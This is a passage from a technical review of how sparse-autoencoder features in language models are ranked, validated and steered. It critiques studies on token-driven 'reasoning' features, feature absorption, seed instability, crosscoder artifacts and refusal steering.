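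Bal matched features by the geometry of their decoder directions, so these cases do not show that discrimination scores select inert features. The shared feature doesn't fire on concept 8, so its discrimination score for that concept would have been near zero. In this toy example, selecting features by that score would have avoided the failed ablation but also missed a feature that steers the output well. In Guo and colleagues' two-coordinate example, selecting by discrimination score leads to the opposite error, choosing a useless unit.

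The exact rates deserve little weight. The inert share of up to 77% that Bal's abstract reports for the degraded SAE comes from an earlier run. It counts 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and only one of the 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold. The results also depend heavily on the details of training, since the $k=13$ setting recovered about 11% of the concepts on average in the earlier runs, compared with 82% in the deterministic version. The re-audit covers one training run for each SAE. Its concepts occur independently, and Bal tested them one at a time in a model with a single output layer. The results therefore give little indication of how often a language model stores concepts in opposite directions, or whether a large SAE would learn a separate feature for each.

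Bal made a first attempt to test this on GPT-2 with 83 hand-written concepts. The true directions were unknown, so Bal approximated each one by the difference in mean activations between eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Bal also lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts cleared it, and one of their seven matched features was inert.

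## Tests of whether a top-ranked feature detects the behaviour

Researchers can test whether a top-ranked feature detects a behaviour before testing whether it causes that behaviour. A feature that separates reasoning from other text might be responding to the word "wait" or to mathematical topics, or, if there are few prompts, might separate them by chance. Researchers can check this without editing the model, by changing the text to see whether the feature still responds or by recomputing the ranking on different data.

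### Reasoning features and their trigger words

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. Several research groups have looked for SAE features that are more active on such text than on ordinary text, and called them reasoning features. Ma and colleagues selected features the same way and then tried to prove the label wrong.

Their reasoning texts came from s1K, 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, or from General Inquiry, which has questions from many fields. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each corpus, cut them to 64 tokens, and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d among those that passed minimum thresholds. They tested seven combinations of model and layer, plus three further models, with both reasoning datasets. Two repeats, which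 ranked features by AUROC and by frequency ratio, brought the total to 22 configurations. The selected features separated the texts fairly well, with an average d between 0.60 and 1.04.

Ma and colleagues first tested whether a few words are enough to activate a feature. For each feature, they identified the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary texts, for instance by putting three tokens at the start, and measured the increase in activation, again as a Cohen's d. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by the most effective one. A feature was token-driven if d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if d was at least 0.5 but below 0.8, weakly token-driven if d was at least 0.2 but below 0.5, and context-dependent if d was below 0.2. The table gives some of the results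 for s1K, as numbers of features out of 100 (78 for Gemma-2-9B).

| Model and layer | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent | Average d from insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 21 | 6 | 7 | 23 | 42 | 0.29 |
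| Gemma-2-2B, 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 | 0.28 |

In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the features responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. The share of features that were token-driven ranged from 1% to 66%, and was very low in the two Gemma-2 models. The models came with different SAEs, so this difference may be due more to the SAEs than to the models.

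For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, inserting the tokens raised the average activation across features from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But a few very active features dominate that average. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so for a typical feature the tokens reproduced only part of the difference. The baseline was unaltered text, not text with random insertions. Putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the features in this configuration, and some of that effect might come just from disturbing the beginning of the text.

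For the context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. Gemini received a feature's top tokens and the passages that activated it most, proposed a pattern the feature might respond to, and wrote two kinds of text. The first kind contained the pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original passages. The second kind paraphrased a reasoning passage, and counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five new texts of each kind per round, and could stop after finding three false positives and three false negatives.

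One feature was active on passages such as "Initially, I need to examine the steps involved" and on a sentence about tourists who first need to cross a jungle to reach a temple. Another was active on a passage about multiplying 63 by 4 and then by 100, and on instructions for wrapping plates separately. None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 117 from the three additional models passed the test.

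### How sparsity can preserve a cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues also propose a reason why SAEs would produce such features. Suppose every reasoning passage contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along with content that varies from passage to passage. They model the activation as

$$h=a\,v_1+b\sum_{i=2}^{k}\xi_i\,v_i ,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, $a$ is the strength of the cue, and the $\xi_i$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $1/(k-1)$. This variance keeps the expected squared length of the varied part at $b^2$, however many directions it covers. The SAE gets a perfect dictionary that contains exactly these $k$ directions, and its activations $z_i$ minimise

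$$\Bigl\lVert h-\sum_i z_i v_i\Bigr\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i| .$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, the penalty shrinks each coordinate of $h$ by $\lambda/2$, just as it does for a lone feature, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is a single large coordinate, so it survives as $a-\lambda/2$. The varied part consists of $k-1$ coordinates with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As $k$ grows, these get smaller, and nearly all of them eventually fall below the threshold. The theorem bounds what remains:

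$$E\Bigl[\sum_{i=2}^{k}z_i^2\Bigr]\le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

For example, with $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the cue keeps 75% of its strength. The SAE keeps about 42% of the varied part's squared length if that part covers 4 directions, but only 0.24% if it covers 100 (the bound gives 1.4%). Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

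The theorem shows that sparsity can have this effect, but much of the result follows from the model's assumptions. The varied part of the model is pure noise, so it has no recurring structure for a dictionary to learn. Real reasoning probably has recurring parts, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases, and an SAE could learn a feature for each. The varied coordinates also average zero. If they average zero on ordinary text too, their activation differences are zero even without a sparsity penalty, so the score alone would be enough to select the cue.

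### What the failed tests rule out

Under Ma and colleagues' strict definition, a genuine reasoning feature must activate reliably on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that uses the same phrases, and remain stable when the reasoning is reworded. Few detectors of any kind would pass their test, which uses up to 50 texts designed to produce false positives and another 50 designed to produce false negatives. A feature that was right on 95% of natural passages could easily fail. They did not run the test on features for a simpler concept, such as a programming language, so it is unclear whether any SAE feature would pass.

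Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One paraphrase, apparently of the passage about multiplying 63 by 400, begins "Large number multiplication gets simpler with patterns like powers of ten". It keeps the topic but drops the calculation. One of the texts without reasoning explains what hikers must do first and next to cross a mountain pass safely, which is arguably a plan.

The selection method may have made better features harder to find. In their settings, Ma and colleagues truncated each sample to 64 tokens, so the ranking may largely reflect how worked solutions begin. Many of the patterns that Gemini identified are openers, such as "Let's break down" and "We are given". Ma and colleagues also required an AUROC of at least 0.6. A feature that fires on a share $p$ of the reasoning texts and never on ordinary text has an AUROC of $0.5+p/2$, with half credit for ties, so it passes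 only if $p$ is at least 20%. A feature that detected backtracking perfectly but fired on only 10% of the reasoning texts would score 0.55 and could not have entered the top 100.

The study is therefore strong evidence that a feature with a high Cohen's d need not be a reasoning feature, but much weaker evidence that SAEs contain no reasoning features. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by activation, and accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

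A feature that fails the detection test because it only detects a cue may still affect the style or length of the model's reasoning, so it may be useful for changing the behaviour. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for "wait" can make the model write "wait" more often, and the extra pauses may come with more backtracking. Earlier studies they cite found that steering features selected in this way lengthened the model's reasoning and raised its confidence.

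Their own steering experiment provides little evidence about this. They took the top three features for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 and added each decoder direction at twice the feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model solved 6, 3 and 8, compared with 8 without steering. The largest GPQA drop, 24 percentage points, is substantial, although the abstract describes these changes as minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. They did not test a random direction of the same length or ablate the features, so the drop could reflect general damage from a large edit.

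### Features that win by chance

Ranking thousands of features also produces errors unrelated to wording. With 20 prompts per class, the standard error of Cohen's d is about $\sqrt{2/20}\approx 0.32$ for a feature unrelated to the behaviour. Any one such feature would rarely score above 0.65, but the best of 16,384 independent ones would reach about 1.3 under a normal approximation. That is higher than the average of the top 100 in any of Ma and colleagues' configurations. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 texts per class, so the best unrelated feature would reach only about 0.18, and chance does not explain their top scores.

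A lucky result can look especially convincing when a feature is sparse. Suppose 20 of 40 prompts have the behaviour, and a feature fires on 8 of the 40 at random. The chance that all 8 have the behaviour is about 1 in 610. In an SAE with a thousand such features, one or two will probably fire only on prompts with the behaviour, and so appear to give no false alarms.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested. Ma and colleagues required a corrected p-value of at most 0.01, which with 16,384 features means an uncorrected value below about $6\times10^{-7}$. This threshold makes even one false discovery unlikely, but with few prompts it would also reject many features that do detect the behaviour.

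Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrowed a more lenient method from statistics that limits the share of false discoveries. For each feature, the method generates a *knockoff*, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but was created without looking at the labels. A linear classifier fitted to the features and the knockoffs together gives feature $i$ a coefficient $\beta_i$ and its knockoff a coefficient $\tilde\beta_i$. The statistic is

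$$W_i=|\beta_i|-|\tilde\beta_i| .$$

If a feature adds no information about the label, its knockoff is just as likely to get the larger coefficient, so $W_i$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with $W_i\le -t$ therefore indicates how many useless features have $W_i\ge t$. The method selects all features above the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{i:W_i\le -t\}}{\#\{i:W_i\ge t\}}\le q .$$

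Over many repetitions, the average share of false discoveries is then at most $q$. Enkhbayar applied the method to a small model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With $q=0.1$, it selected 129 of 512 features at a threshold of 0.158, which implies that at most 11 features had a $W_i$ of −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on the knockoffs being realistic. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, whereas SAE features are exactly zero on most inputs, so the 10% is approximate at best. The method also needs more sentences than features. The SAE had 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation, which excluded most rare features before the test began. A feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak, so the test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 75% of features that missed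 it carry no relevant signal.

A knockoff test also has the same weaknesses as a linear probe. Two near-duplicate features can both fail. A feature can pass even if it only cancels noise in another feature, like the heartbeat channel in Haufe and colleagues' example. Passing also does not show that a feature has a causal effect, as Enkhbayar notes.

Probably the simplest way to check whether features ranked highly by chance is to select them on one set of prompts and score them again on another. A feature that ranked highly only by chance has an expected activation difference of zero on the second set. Features that do detect the behaviour usually score somewhat lower there too, because the first ranking favoured features whose scores were overestimated.

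*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also uses the new data for ablation. The study used 60% of the data to train SAEs on two small models, 20% to assign each feature a concept, and 20% to test the assignment. The concept was the next token most over-represented when the feature was active, relative to its overall frequency. A feature passed if the ratio was above 4. All 16 artificial features, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features, failed.

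The study then took the 600 features with the highest ratios and paired 405 of them with control features that were about equally active. A feature had causal support if removing it increased the model's prediction error significantly more where its concept was relevant than elsewhere. 45% of the selected features and 0.5% of the controls had causal support. Features with high ratios were therefore much more likely to have it, but more than half still did not, though some of those may have had effects too small to detect.

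### Distortions from scale, rarity, length and topic

More data does not remove errors that come from the score or the choice of texts. Ranking by activation difference favours features with large activations, like feature C in the three-feature example. Among the top 100 features for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the average activation on ordinary text was about 16 times the median. Ranking the features again by Cohen's d or AUROC reveals this bias.

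Frequency ratios instead favour features that rarely fire, like feature B in the same example. One check is to compare such a feature with others that fire about equally often, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did. Another is to require a minimum number of firings.

A feature with a high score can still be an unreliable detector if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of prompts with the behaviour and 5% of prompts without it. If half of the prompts show the behaviour, about 95% of the firings are correct. If one in a thousand does, fewer than 2% are. AUROC and the expected value of Cohen's d are the same in both cases, so a researcher will only see the problem by calculating the share of correct firings at a realistic base rate. Collecting more examples without the behaviour also doesn't make up for having few examples with it. If only 20 examples show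 the behaviour, the standard error of d stays above 0.22 no matter how many don't.

Reducing a feature's activations on each text to one number can make the (result) depend on the text's length. A feature that fires on 1% of all tokens at random has a 47% chance of firing at least once in 64 tokens and a 99.8% chance in 640. If the reasoning texts are ten times as long as the others, taking the maximum makes this feature appear to detect reasoning. Ma and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting all texts to the same length. Averaging over tokens also avoids it, but a feature that fires strongly on one important token may then barely register. Ranking the features by both maximum and mean shows which ranks depend on the choice.

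Two corpora usually differ in more than the behaviour. The s1K texts are about mathematics and most of the Pile is not, so a feature that detects mathematical notation would score well. When Ma and colleagues ranked features on both reasoning datasets, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 appeared in both lists, depending on the model and layer. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but we would expect much more overlap if both rankings mainly measured reasoning. Even the shared features included some that detect mathematical notation and formal phrases. Some features may also have appeared in both lists because both rankings used the Pile for comparison. A second dataset is a useful check, but pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour would be better.

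### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes no single feature can rank well because the SAE has split the concept among several. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using first letters, for which the right answer is always known. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and examined the SAE features at that word. In one SAE, one feature covered words that begin with a lowercase L and another covered words that begin with a capital L.

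If two features each fire on a different half of a concept's examples and never elsewhere, each has an AUROC of 0.75, although together they detect the concept perfectly. A less precise feature that covers both halves could rank above them. To find such splits, Chanin and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the best feature, then to the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split.

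Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one concept implies another, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S". An SAE could represent *short* by activating one feature for the word and one for the letter. But it can also build the letter's direction into the word's feature and leave the letter feature off. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the L1 penalty for two separate features is $1+1=2$. The merged feature gives an equally good reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt2$, so its penalty is about 1.41.

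Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second concept could occur only with the first, the SAE's feature for the first concept stopped firing whenever the second was present.

The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 of an SAE at layer 3 looks like a detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085 fires on "short" instead, and otherwise only on variants of that word. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. However, it is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

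Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. A discrimination score for "starts with S" would rank this feature very low, because it is inactive on almost every word that starts with S. The top-ranked feature does not activate on "short", so ablating it there does nothing.

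The check compares the features with a linear probe trained on the full residual stream. Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the features for that letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other feature had a clearly larger estimated ablation effect than the rest and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, since it misses cases in which several features absorb the letter information together or the letter's main feature is weakened but still active. It also depends on ablation, which stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because attention has by then moved the letter information to later tokens.

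### SAEs trained from different seeds

A feature can pass all these tests in one SAE and have no counterpart in another, because SAE training starts from random weights and can end in many different solutions. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They considered a feature shared if both pairings matched it to the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

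Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated the feature. The top-ranked feature for a behaviour may therefore be a sensible detector that the SAE learned only because of its random seed. This can be checked by training a second SAE with a different seed and seeing whether a similar feature ranks highly there. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, and SAEs with an L1 penalty were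 more stable than those that keep a fixed number of activations. According to *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, the training data also affects the overlap.

Seed dependence may matter less for edits than these percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates, for each feature, the probability that a similar one reappears in another SAE. It finds that stable features carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. If so, features that reappear when the seed changes are also better candidates for editing, but the highest-scoring features may not be among them.

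### False "new" features in model comparisons

Some researchers look for the features that fine-tuning added to a model. One tool for this is a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has a single activation but two decoder directions, $d^{\text{base}}$ for the original model and $d^{\text{chat}}$ for the fine-tuned one. If $d^{\text{base}}$ has a length close to zero, the feature seems to be new. The usual score is

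$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right),$$

which is 1 for a feature that exists only in the fine-tuned model and 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that an L1 penalty produces false positives in two ways. In the first, complete shrinkage, the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each strength, which can reduce the weaker one to zero. If a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and $\lambda=0.8$, the crosscoder records 0.6 and 0, so $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 1 although the true strengths would give 0.8. In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses a separate feature for each model to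 represent a concept that exists in both. Two features that each serve one model incur the same L1 penalty as one feature that serves both.

Their check, Latent Scaling, tests each apparently new feature directly against the base model's activations. They find the multiple of the feature's chat contribution that best fits the base activations, and divide that multiple by the one that best fits the chat activations. The ratio should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one. Computing it separately for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses distinguishes the two errors, because a decoupled concept appears in the first part and a shrunken one in the second.

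Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. An L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed the check. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. It doesn't penalise the length of the directions, and using two features where one would do takes up more of the activations it is allowed to keep. Most of its apparently chat-only features passed.

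They then tested whether the score identified features that affected the chat model's output. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's normal output. They used 3,176 high-scoring features from each crosscoder. In the second crosscoder, the half with the higher $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did about as well as the other half or worse. Ranking the same L1 features by Latent Scaling identified the important ones, and near the start of a response the better-ranked half came close to matching the second crosscoder's higher-scoring half.

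## Steering and ablation of highly ranked features

Editing a feature that detects a behaviour may have no effect, and a feature that only detects a cue may still steer well. The only way to find out is to edit features chosen by their activations. The results of such experiments have been very mixed. One feature separated two kinds of prompt almost perfectly but had no effect on the behaviour, while a feature that another group chose for a similar purpose produced the behaviour in nearly every response.

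### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens that it promotes, using two scores. Both scores rely on the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to a vector from an earlier layer. Applied to a feature's decoder direction, the logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, and the top 20 tokens form a list $L$.

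For the input score, they took between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and noted the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the input score is the share of them that appear in $L$:

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|T\cap L|}{|T|}.$$

The output score requires an edit. The model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researcher raises the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. Among the tokens in $L$, let the one that now ranks highest in the model's prediction have rank $r$ and probability $p$. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens,

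$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{edited}}-P_{\text{unedited}}.$$

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is almost exactly 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. On a neutral prompt, $P_{\text{unedited}}$ is close to zero. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the edited model gives to the highest-ranked token in $L$, and one forward pass is enough to compute it.

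Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Only a few features scored highly on both.

For example, feature 9508 at layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at a higher strength the model repeated "hair".

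Few features have two high scores, which shows that the tokens on which a feature fires are a poor guide to the tokens it will produce. This does not show that discrimination scores choose bad features, because the input score is not a discrimination score. A feature that always fires just before the word "hair" would have an input score of zero, but it could separate texts about hair from other texts very well.

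To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered each feature on 50 opening phrases, generated up to 20 tokens for each, and counted the generated tokens that were in $L$. They chose the steering strength that gave the best trade-off between this count and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Even a threshold of 0.01, which removed about 60% of the features, raised the average count by about 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. Filtering by output score also raised the average count within the later layers alone, where it was about 0.8 before filtering.

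Part of this improvement is circular, because the output score and the count are both based on the tokens in $L$. A less circular test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a steered response contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The "2–3x improvements" in the abstract are relative to the lower results that AxBench originally reported for SAEs. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filter also discards weak features without replacing them, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts.

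An output score does not indicate whether a feature is related to a given behaviour, so a researcher would still need a discrimination score, or something similar, to list candidates, and could then drop those with low output scores. This filtering should work well for concepts that have their own vocabulary. It is riskier for a behaviour such as refusing to answer, which a feature in the middle layers could cause without directly promoting any particular words. The "primary" feature is a small example of this problem. Steering it clearly changed the output, but its output score was practically zero because the model wrote "school" and not "primary".

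### Adding features from further down the ranking

Most steering methods edit many features at once, so their results depend on how quickly the features get worse further down the ranking. Liu and colleagues ranked features by four statistical scores (DiffMean, SAIF, STA and SpARE) and steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks: handling conflicts between the prompt and what the model had learned in training, changing the sentiment of a text, and making text less toxic. As they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100, the success rate typically rose quickly and then levelled off or fell.

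They conclude that some lower-ranked features do harm. That is plausible, but the steering vector is a sum over features, so adding features usually lengthens it. Unless the researcher rescales the vector, some of the decline may come from stronger steering.

They also compared the true top 100 with 32 alternatives, each made up of the top 50 features and another 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some alternatives beat the true top 100. This alone is weak evidence that those sets are better, because measured success rates vary by about one percentage point between repeats. Even if all 32 were equally good, the one with the best result would on average appear about two standard deviations better than the typical one. Showing that a particular set is better would require testing it again on new prompts.

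Their remedy, *neighbor integrated feature selection*, uses the top-ranked features as a core and adds the features whose decoder directions are most similar to theirs. The neighbours come from a somewhat longer ranked list, and less similar neighbours get less weight. This is meant to recover lower-scoring features that split a concept with a core feature. It improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and score, though the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. On Gemma-3-12B it helped in 11 of 12 combinations.

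The largest gain was for DiffMean on Llama-2-7B, where the success rate at reducing toxicity rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. The rate without steering was 62.8%, so the plain ranking by activation difference had already produced 18 of the 22.5 percentage points of improvement.

Higher-ranked features also seem to work better on average. Liu and colleagues treat this as a working assumption, but one of their ablations supports it. On the toxicity task with Gemma-2-2B, they kept the core features and replaced the neighbours with random features from the longer list. The success rate was 0.8 to 5.1 points lower than for the plain top-ranked list, depending on the score. Making the list ten times as long also lowered the success rate, by 1.4 to 3.3 points. (The plain lists score about one to six points lower in this ablation than in the main results, so only comparisons within it mean much.)

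Some features ranked near the top can be irrelevant even when the average result is good. According to their automatic descriptions, DiffMean's top five features for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B respond, in order, to creativity in arts and design, differing values in relationships, medical test results, strong anger, and vulgar sexual language. Only the last two seem related to toxicity. Liu and colleagues did not steer these features one at a time, so it's unclear whether the first three contribute anything or the effect comes mostly from the last two.

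### Two studies of unfamiliar names

Language models sometimes refuse to answer questions about unfamiliar people or places and sometimes make up an answer. Two groups found features that distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones. Steering these features had no effect on refusals in one study and a very large effect in the other.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 similar questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly, even on questions it wasn't trained on. One SAE feature at layer 22 fired on 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused, but the model answered two fewer questions about real entities correctly.

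Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each feature by the difference in how often it fired on known and unknown entities, measured at the last token of the name. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types, and excluded those that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. Adding the top unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of the test questions about unknown entities. Adding the top known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals.

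| | Galeone and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steered model | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | the same, plus Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Unfamiliar names | mostly invented | real entities the model knew nothing about |
| Layer of the feature (Gemma 2 2B) | 22 of 26 | middle layers, before layer 18 |
| Edit | up to 50 times the feature's activation | decoder direction, at about twice the length of the residual vector |
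| Refusals | unchanged | almost 100% in Gemma 2 2B, weaker effects in the other two |

Both groups steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, so the model does not explain the difference. The layer probably explains a good part of it. Ferrando and colleagues found that two attention heads, at layers 18 and 20, copy facts about an entity from the last token of its name to the end of the prompt. Steering the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known entities. An edit at layer 22 cannot have this effect because it comes after both heads.

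Another experiment by Galeone and colleagues fits this explanation. When they switched off attention in layers 17 to 25, the model still answered 95% of the questions about real entities correctly, and its refusal rate on questions about fake ones rose from 60% to 75%. Most of the information the model needs from the name seems to have reached the end of the prompt by layer 17. If they amplified the layer-22 feature only on the name, where it fires, the change had almost no way to affect the answer.

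In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) also had trouble steering late in a model. They dropped layer 29 of Gemma 3 4B, which has only five layers after it, because steering there had little effect in early tests. Token position mattered too. Some of their features could make a model that was playing a character revert to the usual assistant, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message.

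Editing late layers can still work if the direction is close to the output tokens, as many of the late features in Arad and colleagues' study are. Galeone and colleagues raised refusals by editing layers 20 to 25 with directions built from the output matrix. One was the difference between words such as "Unfortunately", which often begin a cautious answer, and words such as "The", which often begin a confident one. This direction was also one of their detectors, and adding it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Another detector, the difference in mean activations, separated fake from real entities perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

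The steering strengths are hard to compare, since 50 times a small activation may be less than twice the length of the residual vector. The features were also selected differently. A feature that works for players, films, cities and songs is less likely to depend on a cue such as the odd sound of "Norlandia". Steering the layer-22 feature at the token positions and strength that Ferrando and colleagues used would help separate these explanations.

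Galeone and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They built a detection direction and a refusal direction from the output matrix and found a cosine similarity of only 0.12, with values up to 0.20 in three other models. They take this small but consistent value as a signature of the gap between detecting and controlling. But it may mostly reflect their choice of words. The detection direction is the mean of five token vectors minus the mean of five others, and the refusal direction does the same with four and four. The lists share "I" and "The" on matching sides and "It" on opposite sides. If all the token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give

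$$\cos=\frac{(1+1-1)/20}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}}\approx 0.11 .$$

The failed edit is therefore much better evidence of a gap than the angle. Galeone and colleagues themselves found that such angles do not predict which behaviours a direction can steer.

### Correlation with the model's own success

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) selected features by correlation and got useful results on some tasks. They had the model generate answers, marked each one right or wrong, and correlated the marks with each feature's highest activation over the generated tokens, whereas many discrimination scores compare two sets of existing texts. They steered with each selected feature at its average activation on the correct answers, which kept the strength of the edit close to the natural range.

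They tried three ways of selecting features. The first used only the most strongly correlated feature in the whole model. The second used the top feature from every layer, and the third kept only those top features that raised accuracy on a validation set when steered alone. The table shows average results for Gemma-2-2B, in percent.

| Benchmark | No steering | Top feature overall | Top feature of each layer | After validation |
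|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| BBQ, ambiguous (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| BBQ, unambiguous | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
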